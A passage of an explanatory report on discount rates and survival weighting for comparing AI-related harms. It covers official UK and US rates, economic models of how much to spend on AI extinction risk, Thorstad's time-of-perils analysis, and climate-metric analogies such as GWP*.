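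Christian Gollier pointed out a puzzle in Weitzman's method in 2004. An analyst could instead average what £1 invested today would be worth in a century at each possible rate. At 1 percent it grows to £2.72 and at 7 percent to £1,097. The average, £550, implies a rate of 6.3 percent, and this rate rises over longer horizons instead of falling. Gollier and Weitzman later showed that the two methods agree once the analyst also accounts for people's wealth in each case. The rate then falls over longer horizons if the uncertainty is persistent.

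The effective rate falls over longer horizons only if high or low rates tend to persist. If the rate switched at random between 1 and 7 percent every year, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay just under 4 percent at every horizon.

Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 to test whether the discount rate should decline over longer horizons. Growth varied too little, and its swings faded too quickly, for the standard model to produce much of a decline. They found a strong decline only when they allowed for uncertainty about which long-run pattern of growth the economy will follow. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to fall from 1.5 to 1 percent over the coming century. Freeman and Groom conclude that the rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over about a hundred years and by little more after that. They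 would stop using standard rates after 125 years because small changes in the assumptions alter the results so much over very long horizons.

### Official rates in the UK and the US

The UK adopted a time-preference approach and declining rates in 2003. HM Treasury set the rate at 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that, and since 2018 it has limited calculations to 125 years. The Treasury has announced that it will cut the main rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. It will publish the details with the budget on 28 October 2026, according to the radio station WDEZ.

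Freeman and Groom also recommend a lower schedule of discount rates, starting at 1.5 percent, for what they call social insurance projects, which pay off most when society is in serious trouble. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks, so screening for AI-designed pathogens would probably qualify if the Treasury adopted the idea. The lower rate already reflects the greater value of a pound saved in a disaster, so an analyst who also gave those pounds extra weight would count that value twice.

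The US government lowered its discount rates in 2023 and has since returned to the earlier ones. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for analysing regulations, agencies calculate results at both 3 percent, which represents consumption, and 7 percent, which represents the return on private investment. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the circular, replaced both with 2 percent. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) derives this figure from the average yield on government bonds over thirty years, 1.7 percent after inflation, plus 0.3 points to adjust for a different measure of inflation. The rate fell gradually for more distant effects, from 2 percent for those up to 2079 to 1.1 percent, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

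An executive order in early 2025 revoked the new circular and restored the 2003 version, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance for federal programmes, whose main rate is 7 percent.

The weights below use yearly compounding.

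| Official schedule | Rate | Weight in year 30 | Weight in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, before the cut | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 0.356 | 0.051 |
| UK, recommended for standard projects | 3%, falling to 2.25% | 0.412 | 0.078 |
| UK, recommended for social insurance | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 0.640 | 0.339 |
| US, 2003 circular, lower rate | 3% | 0.412 | 0.052 |
| US, 2003 circular, higher rate | 7% | 0.131 | 0.001 |
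| US, 2023 circular, revoked | 2%, falling to 1.1% | 0.552 | at least 0.138 |

An American agency that follows the restored circular can get two different rankings from the same evidence, as happened with the three hypothetical harms at 3 and 7 percent. It would then have to explain which ranking it acted on.

Analysts also need to check what an official rate is meant for. OMB (2026) lists rates of 3.4 to 4.1 percent based on government borrowing costs. Unlike the rates in the table, these include inflation. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) also excludes them from regulatory analysis, so they would be the wrong rates for judging a rule on AI safety.

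### Spending on AI risk without counting future generations

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) applies these tools to AI by asking how much people would spend to protect only themselves, giving no weight to anyone born later.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a fixed period. The person spends until the welfare lost by giving up another dollar of consumption equals the welfare gained from a better chance of surviving. Jones rearranges this condition into a simple product:

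s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining lifetime, discounted to today and measured in years of current consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the product is 0.018, so it would be worth spending about 1.8 percent of income.

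For the full calculation, Jones assumes:

- a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything
- that spending can remove at most half of this risk
- that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- a life worth $10 million, or 180 times yearly consumption of about $56,000
- a discount factor of 0.99 a year, which is a rate of about 1 percent
- a μ of 2

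A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live would have 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years, so Jones reduces the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that equals about 120 years of consumption. If half of a 1 percent risk can be removed, removing that half is worth 0.5 percent of 120 years, or 60 percent of a year's income. Spending becomes less effective as it grows, so the best amount is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years.

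If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the answer is to spend 8.3 percent of GDP. Halving the value of life instead gives the same figure. If future people together get as much weight as today's population, spending rises to 29.5 percent.

Jones doesn't vary the discount rate, but his equation makes this easy. With the value of life still at $10 million, a discount factor of 0.93, which is a discount rate of roughly 7 percent a year, lowers the best share of GDP from 15.8 to about 9 percent. The rate matters more when the danger is further away. If the extinction risk comes after twenty years, the best share is 10.2 percent with Jones's factor of 0.99 and about 2.4 percent with 0.93.

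Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn values for the risk, the value of life, the length of the period and the two assumptions about how well spending works. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile in 65.1 percent of the runs, but in 33.1 percent the best amount was zero. These were runs in which the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. For example, with the other inputs at their baseline values, an initial risk of 0.1 percent would justify no spending.

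The results make a strong case that justifying large spending on AI safety doesn't require concern for distant generations, but they are a much weaker guide to how much to spend. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars reduces extinction risk, and Jones considers levels of effectiveness from zero to nearly complete. The $10 million value of life also comes from decisions about small risks to individuals, and people might make a different trade-off when everyone could die at once.

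### How much extinction risk faster growth would justify

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a different choice. A planner acting for humanity can keep human control of the economy, with growth of 1.75 percent a year, or let AI take over the main decisions. If the AI shares human goals, growth jumps to between 5 and 40 percent. If it doesn't, everyone may die. The planner compares the total discounted welfare of the two options. If extinction would happen at once with probability p, the planner is indifferent when:

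p = 1 − (welfare with slow growth) / (welfare with fast growth)

The discount rate in this model, between 0.2 and 5 percent, is pure time preference, though one can also read it as time preference minus population growth. The model accounts for rising income separately, through the value of extra consumption. A 3 percent rate here therefore discounts the future much more heavily than the Treasury's 3.5 percent, which includes only half a percentage point of pure time preference.

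These are the results when AI raises growth to 30 percent. The third column gives the earliest date of certain extinction at which the planner would still accept the bargain. The fourth gives the tolerable chance of extinction fifty years after the takeover, on top of a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction.

| Pure time preference | Immediate extinction, μ = 1.5 | Certain extinction, μ = 1.5 | Extinction after 50 years, μ = 1.5 | Immediate extinction, μ = 1 |
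|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | year 3,567 | 0.08% | 88% |
| 1% | 0.22% | year 613 | 0.35% | 69% |
| 3% | 0.28% | year 196 | 1.24% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.28% | year 118 | 3.34% | 34% |

A higher discount rate makes the planner more willing to accept a danger that comes later. If the rate rises from 1 to 5 percent, the planner will accept a chance of extinction in year 50 that is ten times as large. The date at which the planner will accept certain extinction also becomes almost five centuries earlier.

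When the danger is immediate, discounting doesn't shrink it and affects only the value of the futures that the planner could lose or gain. When μ is 1, welfare has no upper limit and the benefit of faster growth keeps increasing over time, so a patient planner accepts more risk. Growiec and Prettner describe this as the general result, but at a μ of 1.5 their table mostly shows patient planners accepting less risk. Welfare then has an upper limit that slow growth also approaches eventually, so faster growth brings only a temporary gain, and a patient planner is less willing to risk a very long future for it.

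The discount rate matters much less here than μ. At a rate of 3 percent, raising μ from 1 to 1.5 reduces the tolerable risk from 45 percent to 0.28 percent. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most estimates of people's attitudes to risk are in that range. But they warn that those estimates may not fit humanity's attitude to extinction, because they come from individuals' choices.

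The figure of 0.28 percent also depends on how rich people are assumed to be at the start. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive. The published results imply that people today start at about 47,000 times that minimum. At a μ of 1.5, they already have more than 99 percent of the highest possible welfare, so they have almost nothing to gain from growth. If they started at 50 times the minimum instead, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of 8.8 percent. The results therefore support Growiec and Prettner's claim that tolerance for extinction depends heavily on how much people still gain from getting richer, but they don't establish a particular safe level of risk.

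Growiec and Prettner also calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up every year to remove the danger, assuming a μ of 1 and annual growth of 30 percent. To prevent certain extinction in year 100, the planner would give up 92 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent but only 27 percent at 5 percent. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, it would give up 87.5 percent at the lower rate and 81 percent at the higher one. These shares are so large partly because consumption grows so fast that even a small remainder soon exceeds what people have today.

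### When AI changes growth itself

An analyst who uses the Ramsey rule for AI also has to decide which growth rate to put into it. With Freeman and Groom's values for δ and μ, the possible rates are far apart:

| Yearly income growth | Ramsey rate | Weight on £1 lost in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 13% | 0.27 |
| 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.79 |
| −2% | −2% | 1.22 |

If AI made incomes grow by 30 percent a year, losing a fixed sum of money in year 10 would hardly matter, because people would be about 14 times richer by then. In a long economic collapse the discount rate is negative, so a pound lost later counts for more than a pound lost now.

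Averaging the growth rates before discounting would be a serious mistake. Suppose the economy is equally likely to grow 30 percent a year or shrink 2 percent a year for the next thirty years. Average growth is 14 percent, which gives a Ramsey rate of 18 percent and a weight of less than 0.005 in year 30. Averaging the weights instead, as Weitzman does, gives 0.91, almost all of it from the scenario in which the economy shrinks. That weight is equivalent to a rate of 0.3 percent.

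Even the averaged weight is right only if the loss is equally large in both futures. If an AI-enabled attack on the banks would happen only during the collapse, the analyst should discount its damage at the collapse's rate of −2 percent. The safest method is to discount each scenario's harm at that scenario's own rate and then average the results, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities.

An AI boom would lower the weight on lost money but not on deaths, so an analyst who converts deaths into money must let the value of a life rise in the boom scenario. Otherwise, a 38 percent discount rate would make a death in year 10 count for about a fiftieth of a death today.

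The Ramsey rule also assumes that the loss is small compared with total consumption. If μ is 1 and a catastrophe halves everyone's consumption, the fall in welfare is 39 percent larger than the rule estimates, because each pound people lose matters more than the one before. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury not to rely on standard discount rates for the largest projects, some of which could change the economy's growth. They recommend calculating welfare directly under each outcome, as Growiec and Prettner do for an AI takeover.

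## Discounting for the chance that humanity does not survive

If humanity has died out by year 80, nobody will be left to defraud or wrongly arrest. So even an analyst who gives everyone's welfare equal weight, whenever they live, has a reason to give later harms less weight. The weight on year t is the survival probability S(t), the chance that humanity still exists in that year.

The survival probability is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the cumulative hazard of extinction up to year t. If the hazard is constant at λ a year, this becomes:

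S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is exponential discounting with λ in place of the discount rate. But λ estimates the risk that humanity does not survive, not how much later people matter, so it can be revised in light of new evidence or policies that change the risk.

The Stern Review discounts the future by 0.1 percent a year for the chance that humanity does not survive. Although this is a low discount rate, it implies a high risk of extinction. Year 100 gets a weight of 0.905, which implies a 9.5 percent chance that humanity dies out within a century. If the rate stayed at 0.1 percent for 10,000 years, humanity would have about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting that long.

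The philosopher Toby Ord gives a higher estimate, a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 0.18 percent a year, and a harm in year 100 would keep 83 percent of its weight. At an ordinary discount rate of 3 percent, it would keep 5 percent. The chance of extinction therefore can't justify the rates that governments use, even at Ord's estimate.

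### When the metric ranks extinction risks

Suppose AI creates an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year for the next 30 years and none after that. The chance of surviving the 30 years is e^(−0.3), or 0.74, so every later harm loses 26 percent of its weight. A programme that halved the hazard would raise both the chance of survival and the weight on later harms to 0.86. Harm from damaged courts in 2070, or from a pathogen in 2090, would then count for 16 percent more.

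This makes the calculation circular, because the analyst needs the survival probability to score the programme, but that probability depends on whether the regulator funds the programme.

A metric that adds up only fraud, wrongful arrests and similar harms would show more harm when a programme to prevent extinction succeeds, because more people live to suffer those harms. Extinction would then count as an improvement, which is absurd. To avoid this, the metric has to count extinction itself as a permanent loss, including the good years that people would have had.

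The value of reducing one extinction risk also depends on the size of the others. Suppose AI and engineered pathogens each have an independent 50 percent chance of ending humanity, which leaves a 25 percent chance of survival. Removing either risk alone raises that chance to 50 percent, a gain of 25 percentage points. Removing both raises it to 100 percent, a gain of 75 points. An analyst who estimated the gain from removing each risk alone and added the results would get only 50 points.

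### A survival path for each policy

A single survival discount rate for every policy can easily count the same risk twice. Suppose AI has a probability P of killing everyone in the next few years. The expected loss in each later year is P times the value of that year. If the analyst then applies a survival weight that already includes the AI risk, the loss shrinks again by a factor of 1 − P:

| Probability of extinction from AI | Correct share of later value lost | Share after double counting |
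|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 |

With this mistake, a 90 percent risk of extinction looks no worse than a 10 percent risk.

The solution is to model survival separately under each policy. Write S_p(t) for the chance that humanity survives to year t under policy p, and u_p(t) for how good that year would be if it did, after subtracting any harms. The value of the policy is:

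V_p = Σ S_p(t) × u_p(t)

The analyst calculates this total for each policy and compares the totals. The analyst can still apply an official discount rate, but only after removing any allowance for catastrophes that the survival paths already include.

For example, if the AI hazard is 1 percent a year for 30 years, Stern's 0.1 percent a year is a permanent background risk, and every year of survival has a value of 1, humanity's expected survival is 744 years with the AI hazard and 1,000 without it. Removing the hazard is therefore worth 256 years. An analyst who weighted the lost years by survival probabilities that still include the AI hazard would get 190.

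*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares policies in this way to value a one-year pause in science. An appendix calculates the difference in expected value between continuing and pausing. The pause removes the risk of a civilisation-ending event for a year, but people still have to get through the dangerous period afterwards, so the pause gets credit only for delaying the danger.

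Gan's scenario for AI development shows that the choice of survival path can reverse a comparison. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, but it drops to 2 percent if a lab spends a year on safety research alone and then puts all its spare computing power into safety while it develops more capable AI. The 2 percent figure assumes that safety research is as productive as in Gan's main case. The survival weight after the transition is then 0.25 at full speed and 0.98 under the cautious policy.

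Gan reports the value of AI services separately from the risk, without weighting it by the chance of survival. On that measure, customers get 13 percent less value over five years under the cautious policy than at full speed. But if a catastrophe would end the services, the expected value to customers is at least two and a half times as high under the cautious policy as at full speed.

### Why the level of risk can cancel out

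It seems obvious that preventing extinction matters more when extinction is more likely. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), shows that this can be wrong. He starts from a simple model, which he credits to Ord, with these assumptions:

- Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v.
- The chance of extinction, r, is the same in every century.
- Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value.
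- The action under consideration changes the risk in this century only.

The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it:

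v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The gain from the action is the extra chance of survival multiplied by that value:

fr × v/r = fv

The gain from halving this century's risk does not depend on r, which cancels out. If the risk is 20 percent per century, halving it this century raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. If the risk is 2 percent, halving it adds only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries. The expected gain is half a century in both cases. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only v, the value of one century.

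In other versions of the model, reducing the risk is worth less when the risk is high. An action that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20 percent and half a century if it is 2 percent. If the action instead cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain when the risk is 20 percent is still only five ninths of a century.

Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century's value when the risk is 20 percent per century, but 49,950 times when it is 0.2 percent. A high, permanent risk keeps the far future from dominating the calculation, even with no pure time preference, because it limits how much of that growth people live to enjoy.

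Prevention still matters. Here v is the value of a century of life for everyone on Earth, so cutting this century's risk by one percent of its current level is worth a year of life for the whole world. Thorstad disputes the claim that prevention is astronomically more valuable than work on problems such as poverty, but he accepts that some prevention may be worth its cost for the benefit to people alive today.

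### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Those that learn to control the technologies become much safer.

To model this, Thorstad keeps the risk at r for N centuries, including this one, and then lowers it permanently to r_L. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains:

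fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_L)/r_L

The first part is never more than fv, but the second can be far larger. It is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

These are the gains, in centuries, from cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
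|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(The text of the paper gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 percent, but its own formula and table give 16.)

Prevention has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, humanity probably won't reach the safe period whatever people do now. A later risk of 1 percent makes the safe period too short to be worth very much.

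The formula also changes how the gain depends on the present risk. The second part is largest when r equals 1/N. With only one dangerous century, a higher risk always makes the same fractional cut more valuable, but with ten, the gain is greatest at a risk of about 10 percent and falls above that. The cancellation in the simple model therefore depends on the danger continuing forever.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 this century, and a colony on Mars might not survive an AI that had taken over the Earth.

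Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose. In Aschenbrenner's model, a society that allocates its resources optimally therefore shifts workers and research towards safety. The risk can rise for a while and then fall towards zero, quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

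In the model, however, danger comes from consumption. Thorstad objects that the risks from AI and engineered pathogens come mainly from new technology. Real societies may also spend too little on safety, because each country benefits when others pay for it.

One participant in the online discussion of Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested, without having checked, that Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly. Gan makes a similar assumption about AI, that each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, though nobody has measured the true figure.

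Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, though that possibility matters most for ranking AI risks. Gan's main scenario assumes something similar, that the danger ends after the 18-month transition, for example because a highly capable AI that people still control helps them make its successors safe.

If that were right and the later risk were 0.1 percent a century, cutting Gan's 75 percent risk by a tenth would gain about 75 centuries. If every later century were as dangerous as this one, the same cut would gain a tenth of a century. The assumption about risk after the transition therefore changes the value of the safety programme by a factor of 750, and there is very little evidence to test it.

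### Whether fear of extinction weakens prevention

If the risk of extinction works like a discount rate, people who learn that the risk is higher than they thought have a reason to care less about the future. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that this could make people less willing to prevent extinction.

In this model, there is a probability M in each period that everyone dies together. If that doesn't happen, each person still has a probability m of dying individually. These two risks are the only reasons for impatience. A selfish person gives the next period a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), because it makes no difference to them whether they die individually or with everyone else. A planner who cares about all generations gives it a weight of 1 − M if the population is constant, because births replace people who die individually but can't replace humanity if everyone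 dies.

Suppose a person's annual risk of dying from causes other than extinction, m, is 1.25 percent, and people raise their estimate of the annual risk of extinction, M, from 0.1 to 1 percent. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.3 to 2.2 percent. The planner's rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, which lowers the weight on year 30 from 0.97 to 0.74. Projects whose benefits arrive slowly then look less attractive, and Growiec and Prettner count projects to prevent extinction among them.

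They allow one exception, which is that people who believe a project will reduce the risk can approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time. This exception is large, since there is little reason to fund a safety programme that nobody expects to work. The model derives discount rates and contains no decision about prevention, so the paradox is an inference from those rates.

The exception makes a large difference in the earlier example, where removing an AI hazard of 1 percent a year for 30 years was worth 256 years of survival. If the hazard is 2 percent a year, removing it is worth about 445 years, so acknowledging the greater danger strengthens the case for prevention.

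The paradox is more convincing when a programme addresses only one danger among several. A plan to stop an extinction-level pathogen in year 40 loses 26 percent of its value if AI has a 26 percent chance of killing everyone before then. The paradox also applies when a risk is high and never falls, as in Thorstad's result for removing a fixed number of percentage points.

Growiec and Prettner offer the mechanism as one reason societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. But they also say political decisions treat M as if it were close to zero. If so, impatience caused by a high M can't explain much of today's neglect, though it could become a problem if people started to take the risk seriously.

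### How long a constant hazard lets humanity last

A calculation posted on an online forum puts humanity's expected remaining time at 8,200 years, long enough for about another trillion people to be born. It assumes a constant risk of one in 10,000 a year after the next two centuries, and a higher risk until then. That long-run rate comes from a guess that today's risk is at most ten times the normal level.

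With a constant hazard of λ a year, the expected time to extinction is 1/λ. A hazard of one in 10,000 therefore gives 10,000 years, and the two riskier centuries reduce this to 8,200. The result depends mostly on the guess for the long-run hazard. If that were one in 100,000, the expected time would be roughly 80,000 years.

Uncertainty about the hazard matters even more. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the long-run rate is one in 10,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is one in a million. The expected remaining time is then about 87,000 years, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the less likely case. Weitzman found the same effect for discount rates. The average hazard also falls over time, because survival is evidence for the lower rate. People still alive after 50,000 years should be about 94 percent confident that the lower rate is correct.

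The calculation also assumes that nobody alive today can change the long-run hazard. If people today could cut it by a tenth, humanity would gain about 900 years even at the original rate.

For most harms that a regulator compares, the long-run hazard rate hardly matters. A hazard of one in 10,000 a year removes only 1 percent of a harm's weight over a century. Using one in a million instead would not change how fraud ranks against a catastrophe 30 years away, but it could substantially affect the weight given to a harm that lasts for thousands of years.

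## Accumulating and permanent harms

Comparing a permanent harm with a temporary one on the same scale requires the permanent harm's total to be finite. A discount rate, a time cutoff, or the fading of the harm itself can keep it finite.

Suppose a harm starts at d units a year and fades at a rate of k a year, so that in year t it does d × e^(−kt) units. Fading adds to the discount rate r, just as growing severity subtracts from it, so the weighted harm in year t is d × e^(−(r + k)t). Adding this up over all future years gives:

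total = d / (r + k)

An analyst who stops counting after H years gets:

total = d × (1 − e^(−(r + k)H)) / (r + k)

The fade rate k and the discount rate r affect the total in the same way, but k is a fact about the harm, while r is a choice about weights. The fade rate can describe a gradual recovery or a constant chance that the harm ends all at once. For example, a regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year does its full harm until it falls, but its expected harm shrinks by 2 percent a year.

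The table applies both formulas to damage of 3 units a year, like that to the invented court system (harm C).

| Fade rate | Half gone after | No discounting | 3 percent a year | 3 percent, 50-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | infinite | 100 | 78 |
| 0.1 percent | 693 years | 3,000 | 97 | 76 |
| 2 percent | 35 years | 150 | 60 | 55 |
| 10 percent | 7 years | 30 | 23 | 23 |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the total harm is almost the same whether the damage is permanent or fades by 0.1 percent a year, halving every seven centuries. Without discounting, the total is infinite if the damage is permanent and 3,000 units if it fades. It would be very hard to find out which is right, because the fading damage would lose only 2 percent of its strength in twenty years.

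When r and k are both zero and there is no horizon, two permanent harms both have infinite totals, but their sizes can still be compared as a ratio. Damage of 6 units a year is twice as bad as damage of 3 units a year at every discount rate and every horizon, so it makes sense to call it twice as bad when there is no discounting and no horizon.

The ratio between a permanent harm and a passing one depends on the discount rate. At 1 percent, the damage to the courts is about 3 times as bad as the hypothetical fraud (harm A), which totals 100 units before discounting. At 0.1 percent it is 30 times as bad, and at 0.01 percent 300 times. The ratio keeps growing as the rate falls, so stating how much worse the permanent harm is requires choosing a rate or a horizon.

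The ratio can fail to show a difference between two harms even when both are permanent. If a second country's courts suffer the same damage from year 30 onwards, the ratio approaches 1 as the discount rate falls to zero, although the first country always suffers 90 units more.

### One act and a continuing activity

The damage in the table comes from a single act. If people continue the activity, and each year of it permanently adds 3 units to the yearly harm, then after t years the yearly harm is 3t and the cumulative harm is 1.5t². The totals below are undiscounted.

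| | Cumulative harm after 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| One act with a permanent effect | 60 | 300 |
| Continuing activity, permanent effects | 600 | 15,000 |
| Continuing activity, effects fade at 2 percent | 530 | 8,500 |

If 2% of the harm fades each year, the yearly harm levels off at 150 units (3 divided by 0.02), because fading then removes the same 3 units a year that the activity adds. Without fading, the yearly harm keeps growing.

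Suppose the activity stops after twenty years. The permanent effects continue at 60 units a year, while the fading effects fall from about 49 units a year, halving every 35 years. A ban would end the losses from ordinary fraud, a flow harm, at once, but it only prevents additions to accumulated damage.

The distinction also affects how much harm results from a delay in stopping the activity. At a discount rate of 3 percent, each further year of the activity does about 100 units of harm if its effects are permanent and 60 if they fade by 2 percent a year. An annual report that included only the harm done in the same year would show 3 units at most.

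### Comparing a flow with a one-off addition

Climate scientists have a similar problem comparing methane, which breaks down quickly, with carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for millennia. If a country's emissions of both gases stay constant from year to year, the methane concentration rises for a few decades and then levels off, but the carbon dioxide concentration keeps rising.

A permanent increase in the yearly flow of methane therefore has much the same long-run effect as a single release of carbon dioxide, since both lead to a fairly stable amount of extra heating. GWP*, a variant of global warming potential, uses this similarity. Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrating GWP∗*, give a version that converts this year's methane into carbon dioxide as follows:

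CO₂ equivalent = GWP100 × [0.75 × 100 × (E_now − E_20) / 20 + 0.25 × E_now]

Here GWP100 is methane's ordinary 100-year value, E_now is this year's methane emissions, and E_20 is the emissions twenty years earlier. The part with the weight of 0.75 treats the yearly change in the flow as if it would last for a century. The part with the weight of 0.25 is there because the climate is still slowly responding to past increases. The formula simplifies to:

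CO₂ equivalent = GWP100 × (4 × E_now − 3.75 × E_20)

The formula initially counts new methane at four times its ordinary value, then subtracts most of that amount twenty years later. The weights come from fitting the formula to a climate model and depend on the history of emissions.

*Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation* (Smith, Cain and Allen, 2021) later derived the formula directly from the extra heat that each gas traps and raised both numbers by 13 percent. The derivation uses the decay formula from the start of this section, with no discounting. It treats the heating from carbon dioxide as if it faded at 0.33 percent a year, which fits well over periods of 30 to 200 years but ignores the part that lasts much longer.

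*Comment on 'Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level'* (Cain, Shine and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of the older weights using three sources that each emit one tonne of methane a year but have different histories. The figures are in tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

| Methane source | Ordinary GWP | GWP*, first 20 years | GWP*, afterwards |
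|---|---|---|---|
| Has long emitted 1 tonne | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| Started this year | 28 | 112 | 7 |
| Has just cut emissions from 2 tonnes to 1 | 28 | −98 | 7 |

The negative figure reflects a real fall in temperature, because the methane from earlier years disappears faster than the source replaces it.

Meinshausen and Nicholls (2022), in *GWP∗ is a model, not a metric*, accept that GWP* predicts temperatures well from a series of emissions, but object to using it to judge a single year's emissions. Another tonne of methane always makes the world warmer than it would otherwise have been, so a negative score has the wrong sign. Two farms with the same emissions this year also get different scores if they emitted different amounts twenty years ago.

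They also show that small changes in methane emissions make the scores unstable. Measured by ordinary global warming potential, New Zealand's total emissions rose by 1.5 percent between 1986 and 1989. Measured by GWP*, they fell by 29 or 38 percent, depending on the version of the formula.

Cain and colleagues had already answered a related complaint, made by Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner in 2019, that GWP* favours countries with high past emissions. They argue that a metric should show how each source affects the temperature, because the Paris Agreement limits warming, not emissions, and that how much responsibility a country bears for its past emissions is a political decision. They add that ordinary global warming potential is misleading, because it overstates the warming from a long-established source by a factor of four and understates the warming from a new source by the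 same factor.

Each side is right about a different question. Setting a fine or a tax on one year's emissions requires knowing the effect of one extra tonne, while forecasting temperature requires the whole history of emissions. If a source emits one extra tonne of methane, GWP* adds 112 tonnes of carbon dioxide now and subtracts 105 twenty years later, so the account is correct only if somebody maintains it for those twenty years.

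The same difference would arise for AI. Suppose a company publishes 100,000 fabricated articles a year and search engines remove a tenth of the accumulated articles each year. The total levels off at a million. If the company halves its output, the total starts to shrink, and the company would get a negative score under a metric like GWP*. Yet every new article misleads somebody, and a court fining the company for this year's articles should ignore the score.

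### When the conversion is stable

*Stable climate metrics for emissions of short and long-lived species* (Collins, Frame and colleagues, 2020) compares flows and stocks more directly. It takes the warming in a chosen year from a permanent increase of one kilogram a year in emissions of a short-lived gas, and divides it by the warming in that year from a single kilogram of carbon dioxide. The result is in years because it compares kilograms per year with kilograms. A value of 3,700 years for methane means emitting an extra tonne every year warms the planet as much as a single release of 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

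| Gas and comparison | Year 50 | Year 75 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane, one release against one release | 14 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Methane, lasting flow against one release | 3,300 years | 3,700 years | 4,000 years |
| Nitrous oxide, one release against one release | 280 | 260 | 230 |
| Nitrous oxide, lasting flow against one release | 15,000 years | 22,000 years | 29,000 years |

Comparing a flow with a release makes the choice of year much less important for methane but more important for nitrous oxide. Nitrous oxide lasts for over a century, so under a steady flow it is still building up in year 100.

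An AI version would compare an ongoing activity whose harm fades with a single act whose harm is permanent. If each year of the activity adds one unit of yearly harm, which then fades at rate k, the yearly harm after H years is (1 − e^(−kH)) / k. At a fade rate of 10 percent, continuing the activity is as bad as a permanent act that adds about 10 units of yearly harm, whether measured at year 50 or year 100. At 0.5 percent, the equivalent act adds 44 units if measured at year 50 and 79 if measured at year 100. The conversion works for harm that fades well before the chosen year.

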